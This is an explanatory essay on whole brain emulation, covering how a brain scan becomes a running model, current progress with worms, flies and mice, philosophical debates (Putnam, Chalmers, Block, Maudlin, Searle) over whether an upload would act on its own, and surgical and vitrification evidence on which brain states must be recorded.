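# Whether an uploaded mind would act without instructions, and what giving it goals would take

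## What is a brain emulation, and what does it mean to run one?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour at some chosen level of detail. An emulation of a particular person's brain is informally called an upload. Nobody has made one. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the plan that most later work follows: scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a computer that is powerful enough.

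A brain scan stored on a disk is only data, and it does nothing by itself. A common objection holds that it stays inactive until someone tells it what to do, but whether it needs a person's instructions or something else depends on what running a model involves.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means software that imitates the low-level workings of another machine. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal workings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues draw the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as its target, a simulation matches the target's outputs by any method, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causal dynamics. By their definition, a language model trained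 on someone's diary is a simulation, however well it reproduces the writer's style.

The 2008 roadmap also has a formal version. A system has a state x(t), which changes under some dynamics f and the influence of inputs I, and it produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with dynamics F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

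No model of a brain can be expected to do exactly what the original would have done. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what it would have done.

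### From preserved tissue to a running process

The work starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically to preserve its structure, remove, and cut into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. For computation, the connectome is a very large table. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition.

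Mapping a brain takes a lot of labour and data storage. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to Mineault. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would need about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage, and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times that.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements in brain emulation by level. The lower levels are a complete scan, a list of the brain's parts and a database combining the two. Nothing runs at these levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom say explicitly that none of them amounts to an emulation. The lowest level that does is a model that produces a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. A higher level is a model with the species' full range of behaviour and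 learning. Above that is an individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. An upload in the ordinary sense has to reach this individual level.

To turn the database into a running process, a modeller writes equations for how neurons and synapses behave, fills in the numbers they need, chooses a starting state, and has a computer solve the equations repeatedly. Modellers then test the result by comparing its activity with recordings they didn't use to set those numbers, or by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body and comparing the body's movements with the animal's.

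### What the scan supplies and what the modeller supplies

Whatever the level of detail, the calculation has one general form:

next state = F(present state, parameters, input)

The state is everything in the model that changes as it runs, such as voltages and chemical levels. The parameters are values that stay fixed during the run, such as which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how much input a neuron needs before it fires. In a model that learns, connection strengths change with activity, so they are part of the state instead. Input is whatever arrives from outside the model. F is the update rule, the set of equations that compute the next state from the current state, the parameters and the input. A computer runs the emulation by applying F to get the next state, then applying F again to that new state, and so on. If each step covers a millisecond, simulating one second of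 brain activity takes a thousand steps.

A connectome supplies only some of the parameters a brain emulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. According to Mineault, it leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, the current the synapse transfers, its delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons. This is largely because electron microscopy captures very little about the receptors and ion channels that these quantities depend on. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve it, preserves more of the molecular information.

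The modeller has to find the remaining parameters by measuring living animals, taking values from the literature, fitting them to data, or guessing. In the best-known whole-brain model of the fly, from 2024, every neuron has the same electrical properties. Recordings of a living brain narrow the choice, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often leave more than one possible set of parameters. They want experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest of the network responds.

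F comes from general knowledge of how neurons compute, not from the scan. Neuroscientists gain this knowledge by studying living cells, and it is not specific to the person whose brain was scanned. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* accordingly divides the problem into "scanning", which reads out one brain's connections and their strengths, and "functionalization", which finds the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. An emulation needs both. The modeller also supplies the starting state and either the input or a simulated world that generates it.

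The modeller need not understand how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that low-level information about the brain and local update rules are enough to emulate it. If a large-scale rhythm matters for thought and arises from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if nobody knows what it does.

### A network of two units

Two made-up units are enough to show how the terms of the formula work together. Call them A and B. Each is either firing or silent, and time moves in ticks. A unit fires on the next tick if it receives at least one unit of input on the present one. When A fires it sends one unit of input to B, and when B fires it sends one to A. Suppose also that A may have a constant internal input, c, which is either 0 or 1:

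- A fires next if (B now) + c ≥ 1
- B fires next if (A now) ≥ 1

| Tick | Both silent at the start, c = 0 | A firing at the start, c = 0 | Both silent at the start, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A | none |
| 1 | none | B | A |
| 2 | none | A | A and B |
| 3 | none | B | A and B |

If both units start silent and there is no internal input, the network stays silent forever. If A is firing at the start instead, the two units alternate forever. With the constant internal input, the network starts by itself, and both units fire on every tick from the second onward.

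All three runs use the same wiring and update rule. The silent run differs from the alternating run only in its starting state, and from the self-starting run only in one parameter. A connectome of this network would show two units and two excitatory connections, but nobody could tell from it which column the network would follow.

### Two senses of "instruction"

When someone says that data does nothing without instructions, "instructions" could mean rules for how a neuron changes, such as "fire if at least one unit of input has arrived", or tasks one might give a person, such as "book me a seat on the morning train".

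On this reading the objection is correct, because nothing runs without neuron rules. A modeller has to write down these rules, F, and a computer has to carry them out. But they are not orders to the emulated person. The rule for A and B contains no aim and no description of a result that anyone wants.

In the formula, a task would be part of the emulation's input, because a task reaches a person as sound or print, which the senses turn into neural signals. It would have an effect only because the state and parameters were already those of someone who understands the language and is inclined to go along with the request. The computer calculates the next state whether or not there is any input. In the self-starting run above, the network goes from silence to steady firing with no outside input at any tick.

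So a running model does not need a task to become active. But two units firing continuously is much simpler than a person getting up and making breakfast, and we can't tell from the toy model which of its three columns a brain resembles.

### How much detail makes an emulation

"At a chosen level of detail" is the loosest part of the definition. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants chose levels four to six, which range from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The choice assumes scale separation, meaning that at some scale larger events are no longer sensitive to finer ones, much as a computer's logic is not sensitive to the exact currents in its circuits.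 Nobody has shown that the brain has such a cut-off, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible without one.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain emulation by a list of requirements. Their "minimal brain emulation" is the least they would count as an emulation, and they contrast it with the opposite extreme, a pure simulation.

| | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
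|---|---|---|
| Connections | random or artificial | complete, accurate connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons covered | a small circuit | roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | one | diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity (lasting change through activity) | none | full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Model of the single neuron | unspecified | several linked compartments in place of a single point |
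| Neuromodulators (chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole circuits respond) | none | several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | none, or very coarse | microseconds or faster |

A model could meet every item on the list and still be a poor copy, because the technical report defines faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match the living brain. The list is a working definition, and its details are not firm. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, his companion to the report for newcomers, Schons specifies milliseconds where the report has microseconds, adds a virtual body, and says that no official definition exists.

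### What researchers have mapped and modelled by late 2026

No existing model meets every requirement on the list. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, has had a wiring diagram since 1986, and researchers have since made about ten such diagrams. Models of the worm in a simulated body reproduce some of its movements, but Schons calls their repertoire limited and often inaccurate.

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished brain map. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Models of the whole fly brain also exist, and they have led to bolder claims. In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems said it had joined a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation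 of a fruit fly in a simulated body*). The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more cautiously presents the fly as unfinished work and a first step. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* soon rebutted the claim. In September, after hobbyists had connected the new male map to video games, Mineault also concluded that no fly had been uploaded. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

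Several groups have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, at the resolution of single synapses, and a fully proofread map is in progress. The larva's advantage over the fly is that it is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in about 80 per cent of its brain. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same animal, which is the data modellers most lack.

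Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues record is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Models of the mouse brain cover only single regions, and one well-known example has about 52,000 neurons. The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders had finished checking only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

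In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. Because the connections were mostly guesswork, the run is good evidence about hardware but very little evidence about emulation.

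Januszewski and Jain write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach", and the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* says the same about mapping it synapse by synapse, citing both cost and technical difficulty. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is more hopeful, setting a ten-year goal of a connectome-based model of a primate brain and a twenty-year goal of a functional model of the human brain. These goals are for a proposed research programme that does not yet exist in coordinated form.

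## Is stored brain data an agent, or only a file?

An agent is a system that pursues goals through its own actions, and a goal is an outcome that the system tends to bring about by adjusting its behaviour to circumstances. A complete scan of someone's brain would be a very large file and would not pursue any goals. Many people who reject uploading think it could never be more than a file, though some of their reasons are much better than others.

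### Why people call it only data

Mark Gubrud, who writes on emerging technologies and war, objects to the idea that a mind is information. In a guest post on a *New Atlantis* blog, he argues that information, so far as anyone knows, does not exist without a physical thing that represents it. He thinks enthusiasts who talk of transferring a "pattern" from brain to machine are in effect describing a soul.

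Another common view is that brain data would need an animating force, which a programmer would have to add to the software. Denyse O'Leary gives a religious version in Mind Matters' *Consciousness Can’t Be Uploaded as AI?*, where she writes that, from a traditional perspective, the immortal mind that had the memories has moved on and is not in the computer. She also quotes William Egginton, a humanities professor, who gives a secular version. In his view, uploaded memories would amount to a more detailed photo album, because nobody can transfer the ego that ties a person's experiences together over time.

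For readers who don't believe in an immortal mind, O'Leary also argues that memories and quirks separated from a live human body are "just data".

Gubrud's premise is true, and nobody who wants to run an emulation has to deny it, since a running emulation would be a physical process in a computer. His objection is that the person would not survive, because taking a brain apart kills its owner and the result is some kind of copy. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, makes a related point with a fax machine. The machine sends the writing and leaves the paper behind, so a person could be faxed only if the person were the writing and not the paper. A novel survives this kind of scanning, unlike a painting. If minds are like novels, there could be any number of copies of one mind, all with an equal claim to be the person. But these disputes are about who the copy would be, and a copy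 with no claim to be the original might still act on its own.

Egginton's comparison with a photo album bears on action, because the pictures in an album have no effect until someone looks at them. In a running emulation, the connection strengths that hold a memory are among the numbers from which the computer calculates the next state, so they change what the model does whenever activity reaches them, without anyone looking them up. O'Leary is right about a disk full of anecdotes, because nothing in the anecdotes determines what happens next, but the data in a running brain emulation does. Her insistence on a living body is a separate matter. Some theorists hold that agency needs a body that maintains itself. If an emulation failed to be an agent on that view, the reason would be its lack of such a body, not its origin as a file.

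### What has to be added to the file

The main reply is that a stopped brain is inert too. Chemically fixed tissue keeps most of its wiring and does nothing, although it was part of an agent a few hours earlier. So a stored scan could do nothing and still have whatever made the person active.

In a working brain, unlike a stopped one, molecules move and react, and signals arrive from the body and the world. An emulation needs counterparts to these: an update rule, a processor that applies the rule, and input. None of these is a task, and even the input can be the sight of an empty room, which contains no instructions.

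The last step concerns dispositions, the things a person would do if this or that happened. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a disposition, to a first approximation, as a list of conditionals: if input i₁ arrives, output o₁ follows, and so on. A capacity also mentions what is going on inside: if the system is in state s and input i arrives, output o follows. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, writes the rule for a whole machine in the same way:

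(I, S) → (S′, O)

When a system in state S receives input I, it moves to a new state S′ and produces output O. This is the update rule with the output included.

Suppose a father gets up when his baby cries. In an emulation of him, the sound enters as input, and his particular state and parameters turn it, over thousands of small steps, into signals for the leg muscles. If the model is faithful, the conditional "if the baby cries, he gets up" is true of it because it was true of him. No programmer has to write that rule, and needing to add it would be a sign that something was missing from the model.

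On one reading, the condition "if the model is faithful" makes the argument close to circular, because a faithful emulation is by definition one that behaves as the person would, through the same causes, and so has the person's dispositions. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis, which isn't circular, is that copying the small parts and their rules is enough to reproduce those dispositions, without anyone having to list them first. Nobody has yet shown this for a whole brain of any size.

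The comparison with a stopped brain is also limited. If surgeons could restart a stopped brain, the chemistry of its cells would determine how its state changed from moment to moment. A file that describes the cells has no such chemistry, so someone has to write equations to take its place.

### How much the software might supply

The less detail a model includes, the more room those equations leave for the modeller's own ideas. A model that follows individual molecules uses the rules of chemistry, which are the same for every brain and have no place for a purpose. In a model that treats each neuron as a point, the modeller replaces most of the chemistry with a summary and has to decide what goes into it, for example how the chemical signals of hunger alter firing. The neurons in the 2024 fly model are electrically identical, so anything that depends on electrical differences between cells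 is absent unless the modeller adds something to produce it.

In a model built from high-level modules, a programmer could write a hunger module that raises the priority of finding food whenever a number called "energy" drops. The model would then look for food because of that code, whatever the scan contained. The objection that software would be animating the data is correct for this kind of model.

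Modellers could test whether a simulated fly's behaviour comes from the scan or the software by keeping the software and changing the scan. If they shuffle the connections at random and the fly still walks to the sugar, the walking came from the software. If the fly no longer does so, or if loading another individual's scan produces that individual's habits, the behaviour depends on the scan. The result could easily be mixed, with the scan determining whether the fly turns left or right and the software making it take steps.

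### Running a mind and replaying a recording

A computer can also produce the right behaviour without running anything like a mind. Suppose engineers run an emulation that controls a robot for an hour, log every state, and then play the log back into the same robot. The robot makes the same gestures in the same order. Most people would say that the first hour was a running mind and the second only a recording. Explaining the difference is hard, and a well-known argument by Hilary Putnam implies that there is none.

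Putnam published the argument in 1988, and Chalmers sets it out in detail. It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines defined by a list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven stages, s₁ to s₇, and defines "a" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence of A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The method works for any automaton without input, however complicated, because one can always group the rock's stages to match.

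For automata with input and output, Putnam made the weaker claim that anything with the right outward behaviour implements the automaton, whatever happens inside. He concluded that having a mind can't consist in running the right program. Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that John Searle later argued, similarly, that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a popular version of the argument in a dispute about uploading, complaining on Econlib (2012) that if a mind is a "signal processor" in a broad enough sense, then so is a rock.

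If Putnam were right, both the disk storing the file and the shelf it sits on would already be running the person, so loading the file into a computer would make no meaningful difference.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton, and that a match must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b. An automaton also has rules for states that it doesn't visit on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The two-unit network that starts with A firing alternates just like Putnam's automaton, but it would also have done something definite if both units had started silent.

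Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how far it can go. He supposes that the object has a clock, which reliably passes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the unused dial settings stand in for the unvisited states. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers takes this to show how little such automata can describe, since each is just one or more lines of states that end in loops. Once there is input, the lines branch, as a person's life does. If the phone had rung, the afternoon would have gone differently. "Cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way," he writes. A videotape of his life might go through the same states as he did, but it would not be a cognitive system.

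Someone can tell the emulation from the playback by knocking on the door. The father in the emulation looks up, while the playback goes on pouring tea because nobody knocked during the logged hour. An agent adjusts its behaviour to circumstances. The playback doesn't, so it isn't an agent, even if nobody knocks and the two robots move identically all afternoon.

### Block's lookup table

Block had already described a machine that would pass the knock test, in his case by holding typed conversations. Programmers start with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, which is a very large but finite number. They pick out all the strings in which one party's replies make sense, and they might choose replies that fit a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They store these strings on tape. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin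 with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way through the conversation.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything, including questions that nobody asks, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot with every behavioural capacity of a human, because an intelligent creature could have senses that distinguish only a finite number of stimuli in a finite time. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He thinks that if the machine lacks intelligence, its linguistic behaviour reveals this, and that Block's appeal to inner processes is unnecessary.

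Nobody could build Block's lookup table of conversations. He cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test of about a hundred sentences would then need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, which is fair because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. For uploading, it matters more where the replies come from. To fill in the table for a real Aunt Bertha, the programmers would need a theory of her psychology or physiology good enough to predict her answer in every possible conversation, so they would more or less have to emulate her first and store the results.

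The table is still a problem for Chalmers because it has responses even to inputs that never came, and he admits that his first repair doesn't exclude it. An object with a dial and a full record of its past inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour, so a simple device can count as carrying out a complicated calculation that it never performs. He attributes this to treating each state as a single item with no parts, and replaces the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each entry has its own rule for changing and corresponds to a separate region of the physical system. For a brain, the entries might represent neurons. The machine then has to satisfy every conditional of the form "if this neuron had been in a different state, these others would have changed in such a way". A table of conversations can't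 satisfy them because it has no parts that correspond to neurons.

| | Produces behaviour | Responds correctly to inputs that never came | Parts affect each other as the brain's parts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan on a disk | no | no | no |
| Playback of a logged run | yes | no | no |
| Block's machine | yes | yes, until its strings run out | no |
| Faithful emulation | yes | yes | yes, at the chosen level of detail |

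A system could still fake the computation, but each part would have to carry a record of what every other part had been doing. With only three parts, these records would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concedes that such fakes remain logically possible and that his account ought to rule them out. He also worries that his account is too strict. Ordinary computers move data around in memory, so one simulated neuron may not keep to one region of the hardware. He suggests showing first that the computer implements a more complex automaton, and second that this automaton stands in the right mathematical relation to the original one, but he leaves the details open. An upload on ordinary hardware would need something like this second stage.

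A robot that chose its actions from a big enough lookup table would count as an agent under the plain definition, for as long as the table lasted. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to add a condition about inner workings, as Block does. A faithful emulation would meet such a condition more easily than any other program, because its modellers set out to copy the brain's inner workings.

### Maudlin's idle machines

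Chalmers's answer makes a system's status depend partly on things that never happen. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already argued that this causes serious trouble if the status in question is being conscious. He takes three claims and tries to show that they can't all be true:

- For any conscious experience, there is some program such that any machine that runs it, on the right data, has that experience.
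- Nothing has the experience unless it is performing some non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so putting an inert object beside it, one that never interacts with it, changes nothing.

Maudlin's example involves two machines, which *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls Klara and Olympia. Klara is a proper computer running a program that is supposed to produce an experience, and it is given one particular input. Olympia goes through the same series of states, but only because its builder set them up in advance, like the playback of the log. Someone who thinks computation produces consciousness will say that Olympia isn't conscious, because it couldn't have handled any other input. So Maudlin puts a copy of Klara next to each of Olympia's steps, ready to take over if the input differs. The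 whole assembly now responds correctly to any input, so that person has to say that it is conscious. Yet on the original input none of the copies moves, and Olympia does exactly what it did before.

Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) objects that his machine, Olympia, isn't computing, because her input isn't an active cause of what she does. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. Chalmers grants in a note that the argument needs a full treatment of its own. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, challenges Chalmers on similar grounds. He gives up Putnam's strong claim and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the sequence of states in a given program's run.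 If the responses a system would have given to other inputs don't count, as Bishop holds, only the states it actually goes through can settle whether it is running the program.

These arguments may well be a problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for experience, but they are much weaker objections to a claim about agency. Two smoke alarms, one with a battery and one without, behave identically on a day without smoke, but only the one with the battery is guarding the house. The battery matters even while idle because guarding a house depends partly on what would happen if there were a fire. Pursuing a goal likewise depends partly on what would happen if circumstances changed, and Olympia could cope with such a change only with the standby machines.

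### Whether a simulation could want anything

Searle makes his best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a Chinese speaker might have given. The man is running a program, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be how the brain produces intentionality, the feature by which thoughts are about things. He argues that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines that think.

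An obvious answer is to simulate the neurons themselves, as an emulation does. A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* quotes Searle's reply that a simulation that copies only the formal structure of neuron firings leaves out the brain's causal properties, including its ability to produce intentional states. People often make the same point by saying that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet.

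Unlike a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet, a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, because adding doesn't depend on what the calculator is made of. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like getting wet or more like adding, so the storm example can't settle it. Maudlin also finds a gap in the Chinese room argument. Suppose the man ran by hand a program that was supposed to produce a toothache. Nobody would expect his own tooth to hurt. If the program did produce a toothache, it would belong to some other subject, so the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the room understands it. Chalmers argues much the same. The room contains two causal systems, the man's brain and the marks on paper, and there could be two minds.

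Block is closer to Searle. He imagines what amounts to an upload, a computer that holds a theory of neurophysiology and the present state of all your neurons, and simulates you by calculating how those states change. He calls this computer "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete. In a note, he adds that some systems of this general kind would be intelligent, and that the unintelligent ones are those whose states don't cause one another the way our mental states do. An emulation that meets Chalmers's conditions might pass that test.

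These arguments give no reason to expect an upload to do nothing. Searle's argument depends on the man in the room giving good answers. A robot controlled by an emulation would reach out a real arm and lift a real cup. Block says that a similar machine, which calculates the paths of all the particles in your body, could control a robot able to behave exactly as you would in any situation, and he doubts only whether the machine would be thinking.

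Searle's argument could still apply to goals. If wanting tea requires a thought that is about tea, and programs can't have such thoughts, then the upload only acts as if it wanted tea. Daniel Dennett argues instead that having beliefs and goals is being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by assuming that it has them. In this method, which he calls taking the intentional stance, one works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants. If the method predicts the upload as well as it predicted the person, the upload has goals in the same sense as the person did, and nothing more is required.

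This could seem to include Block's table, which would be just as predictable. Block reports that Dennett objected on this point in 1978 and favoured a narrower definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each added step of the task multiplies the resources needed. Block thinks the amendment fails. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not. Neither reading excludes an emulation, which solves the same equations repeatedly and, as Block points out, needs no more machinery for a decade than for an hour.

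## What would have to be recorded, and how would the emulation be started?

The update rule calculates each state of an emulation from the state before it, so the modeller has to provide the first one. A scan of dead tissue can't provide all of that state, because some of it disappeared when the brain stopped. The emulation could still work if a brain can do without what was lost, or can rebuild it once it is running again.

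### What a brain holds, and for how long

A brain holds information in several forms, which last from a thousandth of a second to a lifetime. The durations below are approximate.

| What the brain holds | Lifetime | Does well-fixed tissue keep it? | Does an electron microscope show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages across cell membranes | milliseconds | no | no |
| Working memory, such as a phone number someone is about to dial | seconds | probably not | no |
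| Levels of neuromodulators, such as dopamine | minutes to days | uncertain | no |
| Chemical changes to existing proteins | minutes to days | probably | very little |
| Gene expression (which genes a cell is using) | days to years | probably | no |
| Synapses and the shapes of neurons | days to years | yes | yes |

The third column assumes aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix a brain chemically and then cool it for storage. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie write in *What are memories made of?* (2025) that this method preserves the wiring and the shapes and positions of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also expect it to keep proteins, fats, carbohydrates and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) in place. But it stops all activity, and the differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration across cell membranes dissipate.

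These expectations are for a laboratory animal under ideal conditions. When a person dies, the brain usually goes without blood flow for some time before anyone can preserve it, and in that time cells may die and synapses may disappear.

Molecules can also survive in the tissue without appearing in the scan. Electron microscopy, for example, doesn't show most receptors and ion channels. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), reviewing work on fly brains in *Connectomes*, warn that a wiring diagram alone also can't specify the state of the neuromodulators or the direct electrical links between neurons. They suggest that differences in glia may help explain why individuals with similar wiring behave differently. This is a particular problem for uploading, because an upload has to resemble one person more than any other.

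### Surgery on a silent brain

Surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation completely to repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart. They first cool the patient until the brain needs very little oxygen, a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. As the brain cools, its electrical activity breaks up into bursts and then usually stops.

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, followed this in 109 patients using an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. On average, the bursts began at 24.4 °C and silence at 17.8 °C, measured at the back of the nose. Patients varied a lot, and only 60 per cent were silent by the time they had reached 18 °C or been cooling for half an hour. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram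 Signals* gives an even wider range, from 7.2 to 23.1 °C, measured in the oesophagus.

The activity returned as the patients warmed up. In the second part of the study, Stecker and colleagues found that the brain's responses to stimulation came back first, then bursts of activity, and finally a continuous EEG. This order did not mirror the order of loss. Warm cells with a blood supply rebuilt the lost voltages, so nobody had to record them and put them back.

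The patients also seem to have remained themselves. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) compared 29 people with mentally demanding jobs, whose circulation had stopped for an average of 27.4 minutes, with 21 similar patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest. Each patient, and someone who knew them well, usually their spouse, filled in a questionnaire on which 3 meant "not much change". The average self-rating was 3.01 for the arrest patients and 3.09 for the comparison group; the informants' averages were 3.00 and 3.03. Only 29 of the 45 arrest patients who were sent the questionnaire replied, and people who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. A questionnaire can also miss small losses, but a spouse would be very unlikely to miss the loss of a lifetime's memories.

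Some patients score worse on cognitive tests after heart surgery, but the brain's silence during circulatory arrest does not appear to be the cause. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, by Chau, Friedman and colleagues, compared scores from before and after aortic surgery. Some deficit appeared in 11 of 29 patients who had circulatory arrest and 13 of 33 who had surgery without it. Longer arrest was not associated with more deficits. HealthDay describes a randomised trial of 74 patients having a different operation. Surgeons stopped the circulation for up to 20 minutes at 20 °C in 35 patients and kept blood flowing to the brain in the other 39. Twelve weeks later, the extra blood flow had brought no added cognitive benefit. Studies of this size could still miss a modest harm.

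Some brains recover poorly after the arrest. Stecker and colleagues found that the risk of neurological impairment rose by a factor of 1.56 for every extra degree of warming a patient needed before the EEG became continuous. The brains may also not be completely inactive during the arrest. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow waves in three of the nine patients with usable recordings, and even a flat EEG doesn't rule out scattered neurons firing. So the surgery is good evidence that people survive the loss of nearly all organised brain activity, but slightly weaker evidence that they would survive if every neuron stopped firing.

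Cooling can even remove some of the structure temporarily. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that spines on mature neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. Something else in or around the cell must mark those places. A scan of a brain fixed while cold might therefore miss synapses that the living brain would have restored.

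### Stopping the chemistry too

At 18 °C a brain's chemistry continues slowly. Vitrification stops it almost completely. Researchers add protective chemicals and cool the tissue so that its water turns into a glass rather than ice, which would tear the cells.

In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) tested whether roundworms keep a memory after being vitrified and revived. They exposed the worms to the smell of benzaldehyde in the first larval stage, vitrified them in the second, revived them, and observed how they moved in response to the smell as adults. The worms had kept what they learned, and slow freezing didn't erase it either.

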